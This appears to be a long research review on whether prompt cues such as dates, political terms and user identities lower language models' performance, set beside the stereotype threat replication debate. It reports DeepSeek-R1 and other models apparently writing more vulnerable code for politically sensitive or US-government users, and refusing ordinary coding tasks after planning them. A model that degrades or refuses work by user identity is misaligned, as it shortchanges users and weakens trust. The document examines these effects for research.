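In late 2023, users complained that ChatGPT had become lazy, and some suggested that it had learned from its training text that people do less work in December. On 11 December, Willison (2023) quoted a result from the developer Rob Lynch, who had given GPT-4-Turbo the same programming task with a system prompt that set the date in either May or December. The average length of the answers was 4,298 for May and 4,086 for December, with 477 answers for each month (p < 0.0000003).

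The difference between the two prompts was about 5%, and the p-value corresponds to a d of roughly −0.34, so it was almost certainly not due to chance. It is much weaker evidence for the winter break idea. All 954 answers were to one task, so the result may not hold for others. Lynch also compared only two months, and any change to a prompt might slightly change the length of the answers. If the explanation were right, we would expect December answers to be shorter than those for the other eleven months, and perhaps August answers to be somewhat short too. He also measured length, and a shorter program can be just as good.

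Semafor called the idea unproven but no stranger than other things people had noticed about ChatGPT. OpenAI acknowledged the complaints, said the change was not intentional and promised to look into it.

### Political terms and insecure code

In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike made a claim with more serious consequences. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* reports tests of DeepSeek-R1, an openly available Chinese model. The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks and added unrelated phrases to the system prompt, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". They ran each task five times with each of 121 combinations of phrases, which gave 30,250 answers per model. Another language model rated the security of the code from 1 to 5. On 85 answers that a person also rated, it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

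DeepSeek-R1's answers had vulnerabilities 19% of the time when the prompt had no added phrase, and 27.2% of the time when it mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50%, which is the relative increase. The absolute increase is about 8 percentage points.

On its own, this example is less convincing than it looks. Each combination had 250 answers, so 27.2% means 68 vulnerable ones. If the baseline also had 250, the difference was about 20 answers and the p-value would be roughly 0.03. Among 120 combinations with no effect, about two would look at least this bad by chance. The example also adds both an industrial control system and Tibet to the baseline prompt, so it can't show which mattered. CrowdStrike says that several phrases had significant effects, including mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and the Falun Gong, a religious movement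 banned in China. Chance would be unlikely to pick out the very terms that are politically sensitive there. But the post doesn't give the figures for each term or explain the statistical test. The OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025), a database entry from two months earlier, gives a larger figure, nearly twice as many flaws for some groups.

The refusals are much clearer. DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, while Western models almost always complied. It sometimes planned the whole program in its visible reasoning and then replied that it could not help. CrowdStrike doubts that anyone deliberately trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests, without direct evidence, that training the model to follow the Chinese government's political line may have taught it to associate these groups with bad things in general.

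A researcher posting as gersonkroiz, in *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, tried to reproduce the finding with a colleague and could not. They compared two of the political phrases with a control in several ways:

- They followed CrowdStrike's method with 20 tasks and five runs of each, and had a model rate the code from 1 to 5.
- They replaced the rating with yes-or-no questions about specific flaws.
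- They checked whether the phrases made the model worse at programming in general.
- They used 282 tasks from an existing security benchmark, which checks code with a conventional program instead of a language model.

None of these showed a noticeable difference. In the general programming tests, the model began to refuse only when the prompt linked the user's company to "a Falun Gong terrorist group".

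This is useful evidence, but it doesn't refute the original claim. With 100 answers per condition, a real rise from 19% to 27% would reach significance less than a third of the time. A commenter also noticed that the first method rated about 85% of the answers as vulnerable even without a political phrase, which left little room for the rate to rise. The researchers acknowledged that they lacked a security background and that CrowdStrike had left out many details of its design. The benchmark with 282 tasks is the best of the four tests because it doesn't depend on a model's judgement, and it also found no effect.

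In May 2026, the consulting firm Booz Allen tested a related claim on newer models. It ran more than 2,800 trials with four Chinese models and one American one, Claude Opus 4.6, and varied who the user appeared to be (Booz Allen, 2026). Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* summarises the results. Three of the Chinese models wrote code with more flaws when the user seemed to work for the US government. The increase was about 130% for Qwen3-Coder and smaller for MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Claude's code became more secure. The fourth Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, had the fewest vulnerabilities of all five, so a model's Chinese origin doesn't by itself predict the effect.

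Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code Technical Appendix* concludes that the user's identity and the political context affect the quality of the code. The firm also calls its results a snapshot from one experiment, with no evidence that anyone inserted flaws deliberately. It sells AI evaluation and technology services to the government, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. The test doesn't replicate CrowdStrike's, because working for the US government is a different cue from mentioning Tibet. A model might also write a longer program for a government agency, and a longer program has more places for flaws. The two studies do share a pattern of refusals. In Booz Allen's test, the four Chinese models declined between 8% (DeepSeek V4-Pro) and 80% (MiniMax M2.5) of tasks on politically sensitive topics, compared with 2% for Claude.

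### Irrelevant text and long prompts

Other changes to a prompt have much larger and more consistent effects than most of these cues. In 2023, Freda Shi and colleagues added one irrelevant sentence to school maths problems, and the models of the time solved far fewer of them. The same year, Nelson Liu and colleagues gave models a question and a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer. The models did best when that document came first or last and worst when it was in the middle. In the worst case, GPT-3.5-Turbo answered less accurately with the documents than without them.

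Long prompts remained a problem even after models could accept much more text. NoLiMa, a 2025 benchmark, tests whether a model can find a fact in a long text when the question shares almost no words with the fact. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99.3% with short texts to 69.7% at 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and most of the other models lost more than half of their short-text accuracy. The strongest models of late 2026 probably do better.

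In the Igbo study, changing the language from English to Igbo cut Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 99.0% to 46.1%, a far bigger change than any persona made in any of the models on the same questions.

Irrelevant text gives the model more to sort through, and a question in a less familiar language is harder to understand, so we would expect both to hurt performance. Both arguably change the task, so they are not pure cases of context-triggered degradation. A few words about the user's identity don't make the problem harder, but they do make the prompt slightly longer. A study of identity therefore has to rule out the possibility that any extra words would have had the same effect.

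## Stating the claim so that it can fail

Researchers have to decide what the claim predicts before they can choose a comparison for such a study. In early 2026, some thirty years after the first experiments, psychologists were still arguing about what stereotype threat theory predicts. Without agreement on the prediction, they may disagree about whether a null result is decisive or irrelevant.

### The dispute over the theory's predictions

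Murphy defines stereotype threat as the worry that other people will see you through a stereotype, whether or not the worry changes your test score. She argues that on an easy test the worry may raise the score, because people try harder to prove the stereotype wrong.

Her broad definition predates the failed replications, so she didn't invent it to escape them. In *A threat in the air*, Steele had already included the threat of being judged stereotypically as well as the threat of conforming to the stereotype. The philosophical essay *Expanding Our Picture of Stereotype Threat* lists many effects other than lower scores, such as lost confidence, less interest in certain careers and raised blood pressure, but notes that most research had measured performance.

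Researchers can test for the experience of stereotype threat separately from its effect on performance. *How Do You Measure a Threat in the Air?* (Kroeper, Hernandez-Colmenares and colleagues, including Murphy and Spencer, 2026) introduces a questionnaire about worries such as being stereotyped or not belonging. In nine studies with 8,533 people, the researchers found that these worries were common across social groups but depended on the situation. That claim could have failed, for example if people had reported the same worries in every setting. However, measuring these worries doesn't establish whether test scores fall.

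Murphy holds that the threat can raise, lower or not affect a score, so no score counts against the theory unless someone says beforehand which result to expect. She does list three conditions for impaired performance, and these could become a prediction if researchers can check them before they see the scores.

The critic who commented under her essay quoted the first line of the 1995 abstract, which describes stereotype threat as "being at risk of confirming" a negative stereotype. The critic took this to mean that people must actually confirm the stereotype by doing worse, and argued that preregistered studies of women and maths have falsified that claim. On this reading, a worry about other people's judgement would be a new phenomenon and need a new name.

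The critic is wrong about the definition, because a person can be at risk of something that never happens, and Steele and Aronson also wrote of students "being judged by" the stereotype. Lower test scores were still central to the theory, as the critic says. Steele and Aronson's "principal hypothesis" was that the threat may interfere with students' intellectual functioning, particularly in standardised tests, and they suspected that it contributed powerfully to group differences in scores. Two years later, Steele wrote that the threat "dramatically depresses" the scores of high-achieving women and African Americans.

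AI researchers still repeat this version. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), which is about members of stereotyped groups probing models for harmful behaviour, describes stereotype threat as a well-documented phenomenon that undermines performance, and gives women's maths scores as the example. Using one name for both the worry and the lower score makes it easy to mistake evidence of the worry for evidence of the lower score.

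In the fourth study of Steele and Aronson's 1995 paper, Black students who stated their race before the test scored lower than Black students who didn't, but they reported no more stereotype threat on a questionnaire afterwards. Steele and Aronson suggested that the hard test had left all the Black students feeling somewhat threatened by then. They may have been right, but if stereotype threat is an experience, the study provides no direct evidence that stating their race produced it.

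The other commenter, evidently Spencer, knows the theory's history at first hand, since Steele was his doctoral mentor, according to Ohio State University's *Steven Spencer*. Accounts from the time support his point that the theory began with grades and dropout rates. Gifford (1992), in *In the Press*, summarised Steele's 1992 *Atlantic* article as an explanation of Black students' failure at school. In Gifford's summary, students who fear that a mistake will confirm a suspicion of inferiority may stop caring about achievement, and Steele's remedy is "wise" schooling that treats them as promising. The summary does not mention standardised test scores. The Los Angeles Times (1995) traced the research to the late 1980s, when Steele joined a university committee on keeping students enrolled.

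But the theory had acquired new predictions by the time it got its present name. Spencer recalls that the 1995 paper originally used the term "stereotype vulnerability". Steele still used that term in The New York Times Magazine's *Claude Steele has Scores to Settle* (1995), where he already claimed that the extra burden could lower students' performance.

The school programmes that Spencer counts as tests of the theory are hard to interpret. Steele's 1992 proposals, as Gifford describes them, combined high expectations with harder classwork, racial integration and more Black culture in the curriculum. If grades rose, any of these could be the reason, whether or not stereotype threat had fallen, and if grades didn't rise, a defender of the theory could blame poverty or poor teaching. Such programmes may be worth having, but their success is only indirect evidence about stereotype threat.

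Spencer defends the theory but is open to contrary evidence. He reviewed the maths replication paper, recommended publication and calls it important evidence. He also says he has seen a preregistered reanalysis that sampled participants as the original study did and had much less clear results. Spencer says Schmader had argued for that sampling before the replication began, which would give the objection more weight than if it had been raised only after the results were known.

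He also asked Inzlicht whether he would retract his verdict if the large study of Black students finds an effect. That is a fair question for both sides. The critic's bet comes closest to an answer because it specifies a study, an outcome and a number. But the critic would also win if the effect were d = −0.15, which is within the limit of about 0.2 but wouldn't show that the effect is zero. Murphy wrote that she was interested to see the result, but she didn't say which result would change her mind.

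The two sides can run a test without first agreeing on a definition. Stoevenbelt and colleagues define stereotype threat as a fear of being judged, much as Murphy does, but a description of the same project in IOPS's *Methodology and Statistics* includes women's lower maths scores in the theory. The replication tested the same prediction under either definition, and it found no sign of the predicted fall in scores.

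### The parts of a testable claim

Claims about language models can be just as vague. One example is the claim that models do worse when treated as members of a stereotyped group. "Treated as" could mean that the prompt describes the model as a woman, that it describes the user as a woman, or that it mentions a stereotype about women. "Do worse" could mean more wrong answers, more refusals or less helpful explanations.

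People can read the same data in opposite ways even when a test uses a persona prompt and a plain measure of accuracy. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) reports the accuracy of Claude 3.5 Haiku under various personas. The table shows simple averages over ten subjects, from college medicine to philosophy.

| Persona | Average accuracy | Difference from the human persona |
|---|---|---|
| Refugee | 64.6% | +0.3 points |
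| Human | 64.3% | – |
| Male | 64.2% | −0.1 |
| Female | 63.4% | −0.9 |
| White | 63.2% | −1.1 |
| Black | 62.2% | −2.1 |

A supporter of the claim could cite the Black persona, which scored below the human persona in nine subjects and equalled it in the tenth. A sceptic could reply that refugees are also a stereotyped group, yet the refugee persona did best of these six. The supporter could answer that the stereotype of refugees isn't about academic ability. That may be true, but the argument would have been more convincing if it had been made before anyone saw the scores.

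To prevent this kind of argument, researchers need to specify in advance the cue, the population of tasks, the models, the outcome, the predicted direction of the effect, the smallest effect of interest and the result that would count against the claim.

The claim should define the cue exactly, because a label such as "a Black user" can cover several differences at once. To simulate non-native speakers of English, *StabilityBench* (2026) links each of six racial and ethnic categories to three languages. For Black or African American users, these are Yoruba, Swahili and Haitian Creole. If a model did worse with such a user, the reason could be race or non-native English. Most Black Americans grow up speaking English, so the claim should state which of the two it is about.

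The population of tasks is the wider set of tasks the test questions are meant to represent. In *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 had a stereotype score of 0.91 on decision-making tasks and 0.16 on questions about which answer is plausible, where a higher score means more stereotyped answers. Both scores have narrow confidence intervals, so the gap isn't due to chance. The study measured stereotyping rather than accuracy, but a claim about accuracy has the same problem if it doesn't name the population of tasks, because its supporters can then choose whichever tasks suit it.

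Researchers should name the exact version of each model and state whether the claim is about every model or their average. Otherwise, one bad result among ten models can be mistaken for a general finding. They should also specify how the outcome measure counts refusals, since refusals made up so many of the errors in the study by Gupta and colleagues.

The direction matters because cues can help as well as hurt. Personas raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on questions about Igbo culture, and that rise would support a claim that personas merely "affect" accuracy. The smallest effect of interest depends on how people will use the result. A fall of 2 points might matter to a company whose tutoring program answers millions of questions, but not to a researcher trying to explain why a score dropped by a third. The effect size chosen also largely determines how many questions the study needs.

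Finally, researchers should write down which result would count against the claim. A nonsignificant result is a poor choice, because a small study can easily miss a real effect. A better rule is that the claim fails if the whole confidence interval for the performance drop is below the smallest drop of interest.

### Four claims that people run together

When a model scores lower with a cue, people may conclude any of the following:

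1. The score falls.
2. The model becomes less able to do the task.
3. The fall is specific to one group or topic.
4. The fall happens in ordinary use.

A loss of ability would normally lower a model's score, but so could refusing, imitating a weak student or telling users what it expects them to believe. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) used 100 questions about eligibility for government benefits and counted how often the rate of "yes" answers changed significantly with the identity suggested by the user's writing. If a question has only one right answer, such a change means that one group of users gets less accurate advice. That is a serious fault, but the model may still be able to apply the rules correctly.

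A claim about one group needs a comparison with another group. In the Claude 3.5 Haiku data, the Black persona lowered scores by 2.1 points and the White persona by 1.1, so at most about 1 point of the drop is specific to the Black persona. Likewise, if a persona prompt lowers history scores as much as maths scores, a stereotype about maths is unlikely to be the reason.

*Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) uses interactions to test for this kind of difference. It examines whether a language model's errors in scoring essays changed when it correctly identified a student's gender or first language, and whether the change differed between groups. For gender, there was no sign of a difference overall (the interaction was 0.036, with a standard error of 0.048). For first language, errors increased when the model recognised non-native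 speakers as non-native. But the interaction was significantly positive in two sets of essays and significantly negative in another, so this finding depends on the task. The researchers also couldn't assign correct identifications at random, and essays that reveal a student's first language may be harder to score for other reasons.

Whether a cue lowers performance in ordinary use depends partly on how common the cue is. Few people tell a chatbot that it is a refugee before asking it a philosophy question, but everyone has a writing style. A small effect of writing style could therefore matter more than a large effect of an unusual persona prompt.

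### The vague claim, rewritten

Here is one testable version of the claim about stereotyped groups:

> On secondary school maths questions in English, three named models are on average at least 2 percentage points less accurate when the system prompt is "You are a woman." than when it is "You are a person." Refusals count as wrong answers.

The claim is that accuracy falls by at least 2 points. A 95% interval for the accuracy difference from −4 to −2.5 points would support the claim. An interval from −3 to −1 would leave it undecided. An interval from −1.5 to −0.5 would count against it, even though the fall would be statistically significant.

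The table adds a version for each of the other three claims and shows which observations each version forbids.

| Version | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | Models do worse when treated as members of a stereotyped group. | Nothing, because a supporter can always blame the choice of group, task or model. |
| Score | "You are a woman." lowers accuracy by at least 2 points. | The whole interval is above −2 points. |
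| Ability | Accuracy still falls by at least 2 points when the prompt also asks the model to answer as well as it can, whatever the persona, and the model does not refuse. | With that request and no refusals, the whole interval is above −2 points. |
| Specific to women | The fall is at least 2 points larger than with "You are a man." | The whole interval for the extra fall is below 2 points. |
| Ordinary use | The models are at least 2 points less accurate on real users' maths questions when the message mentions that the user is a woman than when it doesn't. | The whole interval for real messages is above −2 points. |

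The version of the claim that covers ordinary use needs a different cue, because users rarely assign the model a gender but sometimes mention their own. A study of persona prompts, however large, can't test this version.

One experiment can support some versions of the claim and contradict others. Suppose that "You are a woman." and "You are a man." each lowered the models' scores by 3 points, with narrow confidence intervals. This would support the claim that telling a model it is a woman lowers its score, but contradict the claim that the drop is specific to women. A headline saying that AI gets worse at maths when told it is a woman would be accurate, but most readers would wrongly conclude that telling it that it is a man has no such effect.

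## Choosing the cue and the comparison prompt

The claim that "You are a woman." lowers accuracy is based on comparing that sentence with "You are a person.", so changing either sentence could change the result. Psychologists faced the same problem with test instructions. They created stereotype threat in several ways and used different kinds of comparison test.

### Either side can produce the difference

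Steele and Aronson described the test as a measure of ability in one study and asked about race in another. Alston and colleagues combined the two cues. Students in the threat group stated their race before the test and also heard that it measured their intelligence, according to The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education's *New Study Finds The Stereotype Threat Is Not a Factor* (2023). Combining cues makes sense for testing whether any effect exists, because it gives the effect more chance to appear. But if scores had fallen, the experiment could not have shown which cue was responsible.

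Varying each feature separately requires many more people. *Racial Identity, Local Majority Status, and Stereotype Threat* varied the task description, the experimenter's race and the institution running the study, with 60 Black students. If each feature had two versions and the students were spread evenly, each combination had only seven or eight students. The study found no overall effect of threat, but it measured risk-taking rather than test scores.

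The comparison conditions varied too. In Steele and Aronson's fourth study, the comparison students didn't get the question about race. In the Dutch classrooms, the comparison pupils read that boys and girls had scored equally well, which denies the stereotype. A difference in scores can then arise because the cue lowered one group's scores or because the denial raised the other's. The table shows two invented sets of results for girls.

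| | Message that the sexes differ | No message | Message that the sexes score equally | Difference between the two messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first message lowers scores | 50% | 55% | 55% | 5 points |
| The second message raises scores | 55% | 55% | 60% | 5 points |

An experiment without the middle condition would get the same result in both cases, but the practical advice would differ. In the first case, schools should avoid mentioning a gender gap. In the second, avoiding it would achieve nothing, and they would have to add a reassuring message.

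The second set of results could fit the theory, because an ordinary hard maths test may already be threatening. But telling pupils that everyone does equally well might also encourage them for reasons unrelated to stereotypes. That explanation would be more likely if boys' scores rose as much as girls'.

### How the Accelerator chose between procedures

The Psychological Science Accelerator is running a large study of Black students that uses several versions of the threat. When the network selected the study, *A Large-Scale, Multi-Site Examination of Stereotype Threat Across Varying Operationalizations* (Chartier, 2018) described four procedures for raising the threat and four for lowering it. The plan that Forscher and colleagues later registered had three of each, which allows nine comparisons between a threat-raising procedure and a threat-lowering one.

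If the researchers split the planned 2,700 students evenly, each procedure would get 450. Ignoring differences between sites, a comparison of two procedures would then have an 80% chance of detecting a d of about −0.19. If 1,800 of the students were in one pair, comparing those two procedures would have the same chance of detecting a d of about −0.13. But the researchers don't know in advance which pair should get the extra students.

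The plan therefore uses an *adaptive Bayesian design*, which changes how it assigns students as the results come in. *Knowing what to know* describes the general cycle for experiments that choose what to show a participant next, and the same logic works for assigning students to procedures:

1. Before the first session, the researchers write down how probable they consider each possible effect size for each pair. This is the *prior distribution*.
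2. They assign the first group of students, usually evenly.
3. They use the scores to update those probabilities, following a formula called Bayes' rule.
4. They assign more of the next students to the pairs that now seem most useful to study.
5. The updated probabilities become the new prior, and the cycle repeats until the study reaches its planned size.

"Most useful" needs a precise definition. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Adaptive Experimental Design* uses a simulation to illustrate one simple rule, which assigns people to each option in proportion to the probability that it is the best. The Accelerator aims to find the pair with the strongest evidence of a fall in scores, so its exact rule may differ. The table applies the simple rule to three invented pairs, with no initial expectation about which will show the largest fall.

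| | Pair A | Pair B | Pair C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students in round one | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Effect size d after round one | −0.30 | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| Probability of having the largest fall | 69% | 21% | 10% |
| Students in round two | 207 | 63 | 30 |
| Effect size d after both rounds | −0.13 | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| Updated probability | 46% | 37% | 17% |

Pair A looks best after round one, so it gets most of the students in round two. The effect among those students is only −0.05, which shrinks the combined estimate to −0.13. In round three, pairs B and C would get larger shares of the students again. The design can correct for a lucky first result because it keeps collecting data on every pair.

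This makes a null result more informative. If even the most promising of nine pairs showed almost no fall in performance, it would be hard to argue that the researchers had picked the wrong procedure, at least among these six. A positive result would need more careful interpretation. Luck partly determines which pair looks best, so that pair's estimated effect will tend to be too large unless the analysis corrects for this. The effect also wouldn't represent the average threat procedure. And because each pair compares raised threat with lowered threat, a large difference could come from either raising or lowering it.

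The sites also varied, from elite universities to community colleges (Brock, 2020, *Massive collaboration*). The theory predicts a stronger effect at more prestigious institutions, where there is more pressure to succeed and there are fewer Black students.

The study has recruited most of the students it planned for. *The Challenges and Payoffs of In-Person Big-Team Science* gives a total of more than 2,500 at over 20 universities. In August 2026, the team was finishing a draft of the results paper to send to its collaborators, according to the network's newsletter (Eftekhari (2026), in *2026-August*).

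### Different signals of the same identity

A prompt can indicate that a user is Black in many ways. It can say so outright, give a first name such as Tyrone, include an earlier conversation with a Black user, or put the question in African American English. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Manuel Tonneau and colleagues tested whether these cues have the same effect. They used 14.8 million prompts asking Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2 for advice about health, salaries and the law. They chose questions for which the right advice did not depend on the user's race or gender.

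For each question, the researchers measured how far each cue moved the model's answer from the one it gave without the cue. They then calculated how strongly these shifts correlated between cues. A correlation of 1 would mean two cues had the same pattern of effects across the questions, and 0 would mean the patterns were unrelated.

| Two cues for the same racial group | Average correlation |
|---|---|
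| Names from different lists | 0.99 |
| Earlier conversations from different collections | 0.92 |
| A name and an explicit statement | 0.84 |
| An earlier conversation and another kind of cue | about 0.70 |
| Dialect and another kind of cue | 0.49 |

The type of cue mattered more than the group it signalled. Shifts in answers for the same group under different types of cue had an average correlation of 0.66, while shifts for Black and white users under the same type of cue had a correlation of 0.98. When the cue was a name, the correlation was 0.99, so names associated with Black people and names associated with white people changed the answers in almost the same pattern. A study that compared names associated with Black people only with prompts containing no name could easily mistake the effect of adding a name for an effect of race.

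Even the direction of the difference between groups depended on the cue. In eight of the study's nine combinations of task and model, one cue gave significantly higher results for Black users while another gave significantly lower ones. Gender differences also reversed in eight of the nine. A study using only one cue would have disagreed with the direction found by most of the cues in 32% of cases for race and 23% for gender.

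A cue can also fail because the model doesn't detect it. When Tonneau and colleagues asked the models to guess the user's race, GPT-5.2 identified 99% of Black users from an explicit statement, but only 9% to 36% from a name, depending on the list of names, and under 2% from an earlier conversation. A null result with one of the weaker cues might only mean that the model didn't detect it. Researchers can use separate runs to check for this, much as the Dutch team checked whether pupils remembered the message they had read.

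But the check has limits, because the wording itself can change an answer even when the model shows no sign of having inferred the user's race. OLMo 2 never identified a user as Black from dialect, yet dialect made a larger difference to its advice than to the other models' advice.

These results concern advice, so they don't show how much a cue would change accuracy on a test. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) has the same limit, because it measured how models portray different groups and how closely they match those groups' opinions. It is still useful for choosing a cue because it systematically varied the wording of persona prompts.

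From a review of 47 papers, the researchers identified three common ways to assign a role:

- telling the model directly, as in "You are a Hispanic woman."
- asking it to think of such a person
- adding a short interview in which the person states her race and gender

They crossed these with three ways to signal the group: a surname with a title, a plain description, and a description with labelled categories such as "gender". They tested the resulting nine types of prompt on five openly available models, using 15 combinations of race and gender for the open-ended tasks.

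The type of prompt made a large difference. When Gemma 3 27B had to describe itself as a Hispanic person, 36.5% of its answers were not in English if the prompt assigned the role directly with a plain description, 69.5% if the prompt asked it to think of such a person, and none if the prompt used the interview. On a maths test, a marking program built for English answers might count some of those answers as wrong, so an effect of the prompt's wording could look like a loss of ability.

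Small changes of wording mattered much less. The researchers wrote two phrasings of every prompt and measured how unevenly each model used distinctive words, such as "heritage", for different groups. The second phrasing changed this measure by at most 1.0 in every model, and none of the changes was significant. Replacing the direct role with an interview lowered it by 2.6 to 10.0. A researcher who tried only close paraphrases of "You are a Hispanic woman." could wrongly conclude that wording hardly matters.

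Names can bring in other information too. Lutz and colleagues found that some models took surnames common among Black Americans to be French, and described one such person as a history enthusiast from Paris. If that persona scored lower, race would be only one possible reason.

### A set of prompts for one claim

A study of "You are a woman." needs more than one comparison. The table sets out a basic design for secondary school maths questions.

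| Purpose | Example | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| No added sentence | – | Whether the neutral sentence changes the score |
| Neutral sentence | "You are a person." | Whether any sentence of this length has the same effect |
| The cue | "You are a woman." | The claim itself |
| Unrelated identity | "You are a cyclist." | Whether any specific identity has the same effect |
| Opposite expected effect | "You are a mathematician." | Whether the change follows expectations about maths ability |
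| Known to lower scores | "You are a person.", with an irrelevant sentence in the question | Whether the study can detect a fall |

Suppose the model scores 80% with no added sentence and 77% with "You are a woman." If it also scores 77% with "You are a person.", the 3-point fall probably comes from adding a sentence rather than from the word "woman". If it scores 80% with "You are a person." but 77% with both "You are a woman." and "You are a cyclist.", specific identities may lower accuracy whether or not they carry a stereotype about maths. The result begins to support an explanation based on gender only if the score with "woman" is lower than the scores with "person" and "cyclist". A claim that the fall is specific to women also needs "You are a man." as a comparison.

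The neutral sentence should match the cue in grammar and in length, counted in tokens because models process text as tokens. No sentence is perfectly neutral. Even "You are a person." might make a model more prone to human mistakes, which is one reason to include a prompt with no added sentence. "Women and men do equally well on these questions." denies the stereotype, like the message to the Dutch comparison pupils, and may have its own effect.

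The mathematician prompt tests the direction of the effect. If the model is acting out what it associates with each identity, this prompt should raise its accuracy or at least leave it unchanged. Accuracy might still fall, because expert personas lowered it on MMLU in the study described earlier. If accuracy were lower with both the woman and mathematician prompts than with the person prompt, a stereotype about women would be a poor explanation for the part of the drop common to both.

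The last prompt protects against a misleading null result. If nothing in the study lowers the score, the cue may have no effect, but the questions may also be too easy or the marking faulty. The maths replication had a partial safeguard, because it detected the overall difference between women's and men's scores. In a study of models, researchers can add a cue already known to lower scores. Irrelevant sentences lowered models' maths scores in 2023, but newer models may ignore them, so researchers should first confirm the effect on the same models with a separate set of questions.

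A comparison prompt known to lower accuracy needs to lower it by about as much as the effect the study is meant to detect. A prompt that lowers accuracy by 30 points can show that the scoring works, but not that the study could detect a drop of 2 points. One way to get a smaller drop is to change only some of the questions. If an irrelevant sentence lowers accuracy by 10 points, adding it to a randomly chosen fifth of the questions should lower the average by about 2 points. A study that usually misses this drop would also usually miss a drop of the same size caused by the cue being tested.

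### Instructions that ask for a lower score

None of these comparisons can fix a study whose cue amounts to an instruction to perform worse, as Gupta and colleagues' instruction to mirror a persona's abilities can. Adding the same instruction to the comparison prompt doesn't solve the problem, because "mirror the abilities of a person" and "mirror the abilities of a woman" can imply different levels of performance. To test a claim about ability, researchers should state the identity without telling the model to imitate it. If they also request the best possible answer whatever the persona, they should include that request in every prompt in the study. A plain "You are a woman." may still lead a model to imitate a woman, though it doesn't instruct the model to do so.

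### Wordings as a sample

A study that tests only one version of the cue supports a claim about that version alone, however large the study is. Suppose accuracy on 10,000 questions falls by 4 points when the prompt includes "You are a woman." Another 10,000 questions would make that estimate more precise, but they wouldn't show whether "As a woman, solve the following problem." has the same effect. To support the claim that female personas lower accuracy, a study has to test a range of ways of creating them.

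Psychologists have the same problem with the stories and pictures they show participants. In *The Limits of Direct Replications and the Virtues of Stimulus Sampling*, Monin and Oppenheimer discuss a successful replication of their own work. Participants imagined seeing a man roll three dice and guessed that he had been rolling for longer if he got three sixes than if he got two sixes and a three. The effect was significant in 30 of 36 attempts to repeat it. But Monin and Oppenheimer wrote that they wouldn't have found it convincing if it had depended on this one scenario, however many laboratories repeated it. They had more confidence in their earlier experiment with 16 different situations involving chance, although it came from a single laboratory. The effect was absent in some situations but appeared overall.

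Researchers can likewise treat the wordings of a cue as a sample from all the wordings that the claim covers. They first define that set, for example every short instruction that gives the model a female persona without asking it to imitate a woman. They then collect candidates from published studies and several writers, remove any that change the task, and choose at random from the rest before seeing any scores. The candidates should include different formats, such as direct statements and interviews, because close paraphrases alone may miss most of the variation.

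Each wording should have its own comparison. "You are a woman." goes with "You are a person.", and "As a woman, solve the following problem." goes with "As a person, solve the following problem." The paired prompts then differ only in the identity word, so the difference in scores comes from that word. With 30 wordings and four identities (woman, person, cyclist and mathematician), the study has 120 prompts, plus one with no added sentence and one known to lower scores. A program can generate them all from a short list.

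The analysis should treat wording as a *random factor*, so that its confidence interval accounts for the chance that another sample of wordings would have given a different average. Monin and Oppenheimer warn that four versions are too few for this, and give 30 as an example of a large set. Testing four wordings is still better than testing one, but the conclusion should be limited to those four. Tonneau and colleagues also recommend reporting the result for each cue and the range across cues. An average fall of 2 points could mean that nearly every wording lowers the score by about 2 points, or that one wording in ten lowers it by 20 and the others have no effect.

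## Scoring the answers and finding out why a score fell

Once researchers have chosen their prompts, they need a test and a way to score it. A poor test can hide a real effect or suggest one that doesn't exist. Even on a good test, a lower score doesn't always mean the person or model has become less able.

### The maths tests in stereotype threat studies

In her doctoral dissertation, *Stereotype threat and differential item functioning* (2018), Paulette Flore, who led the Dutch classroom study, reanalysed data from ten stereotype threat experiments. Some of the maths tests were far harder or easier than a realistic exam. In some experiments students left many questions blank, a sign of strong time pressure. The tests' *reliability*, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than chance, ranged from extremely low to good.

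An unreliable test brings d closer to zero, because random variation increases the standard deviation. The Dutch test had a reliability of only about 0.59, so an effect of −0.30 on pupils' actual ability would appear as roughly −0.23. Reliability was low even though Flore and colleagues took the questions from an international survey that had already measured their difficulty, and tried out the test on 76 pupils, who all scored between 7 and 18 out of 20. The cause may be the choice of fairly high-achieving classes, since a test is less reliable when pupils' abilities are similar.

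Researchers also have to decide how to score blank answers. Counting them as wrong makes a slow student look like a weak one. In Flore's reanalysis, experiments with more than 20% of answers missing had threat effects larger than 0.47 standard deviations, compared with 0.16 to 0.29 in the others. She suggested that women under threat may work more slowly or give up sooner.

*Are Speeded Tests Unfair?* (Stoevenbelt, Wicherts and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea on data from 794 students in the maths replication. Its statistical model estimated how far each student got before time ran out and how good the student was at the questions reached. On average, students reached 10.5 of the 25 questions and got 6.9 right. The threat had no detectable effect on either measure. Women reached fewer questions than men, while the gap in ability was not statistically significant. But the two estimated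 gaps were similar (−0.24 and −0.18), so the data don't show that women differed from men only in speed.

The rule for blank answers can change how difficult a test appears. Van Beilen (2025), in *Psychometrisch Onderzoek naar de Kwaliteit van Onderzoeksmaterialen* ("Psychometric research into the quality of research materials"), analysed the easier of the replication's two tests. She dropped the last ten of its 30 questions because 89% of the 1,031 students had run out of time before reaching them. Most of the other 20 appeared hard for these students, whereas Stoevenbelt and colleagues had found the questions fairly easy. The two analyses used overlapping data, but van Beilen counted blank answers as wrong and Stoevenbelt's team did not, which probably explains much of the disagreement. Whether or not the test was too easy, as the replication team had feared, most students did not have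 time to finish it.

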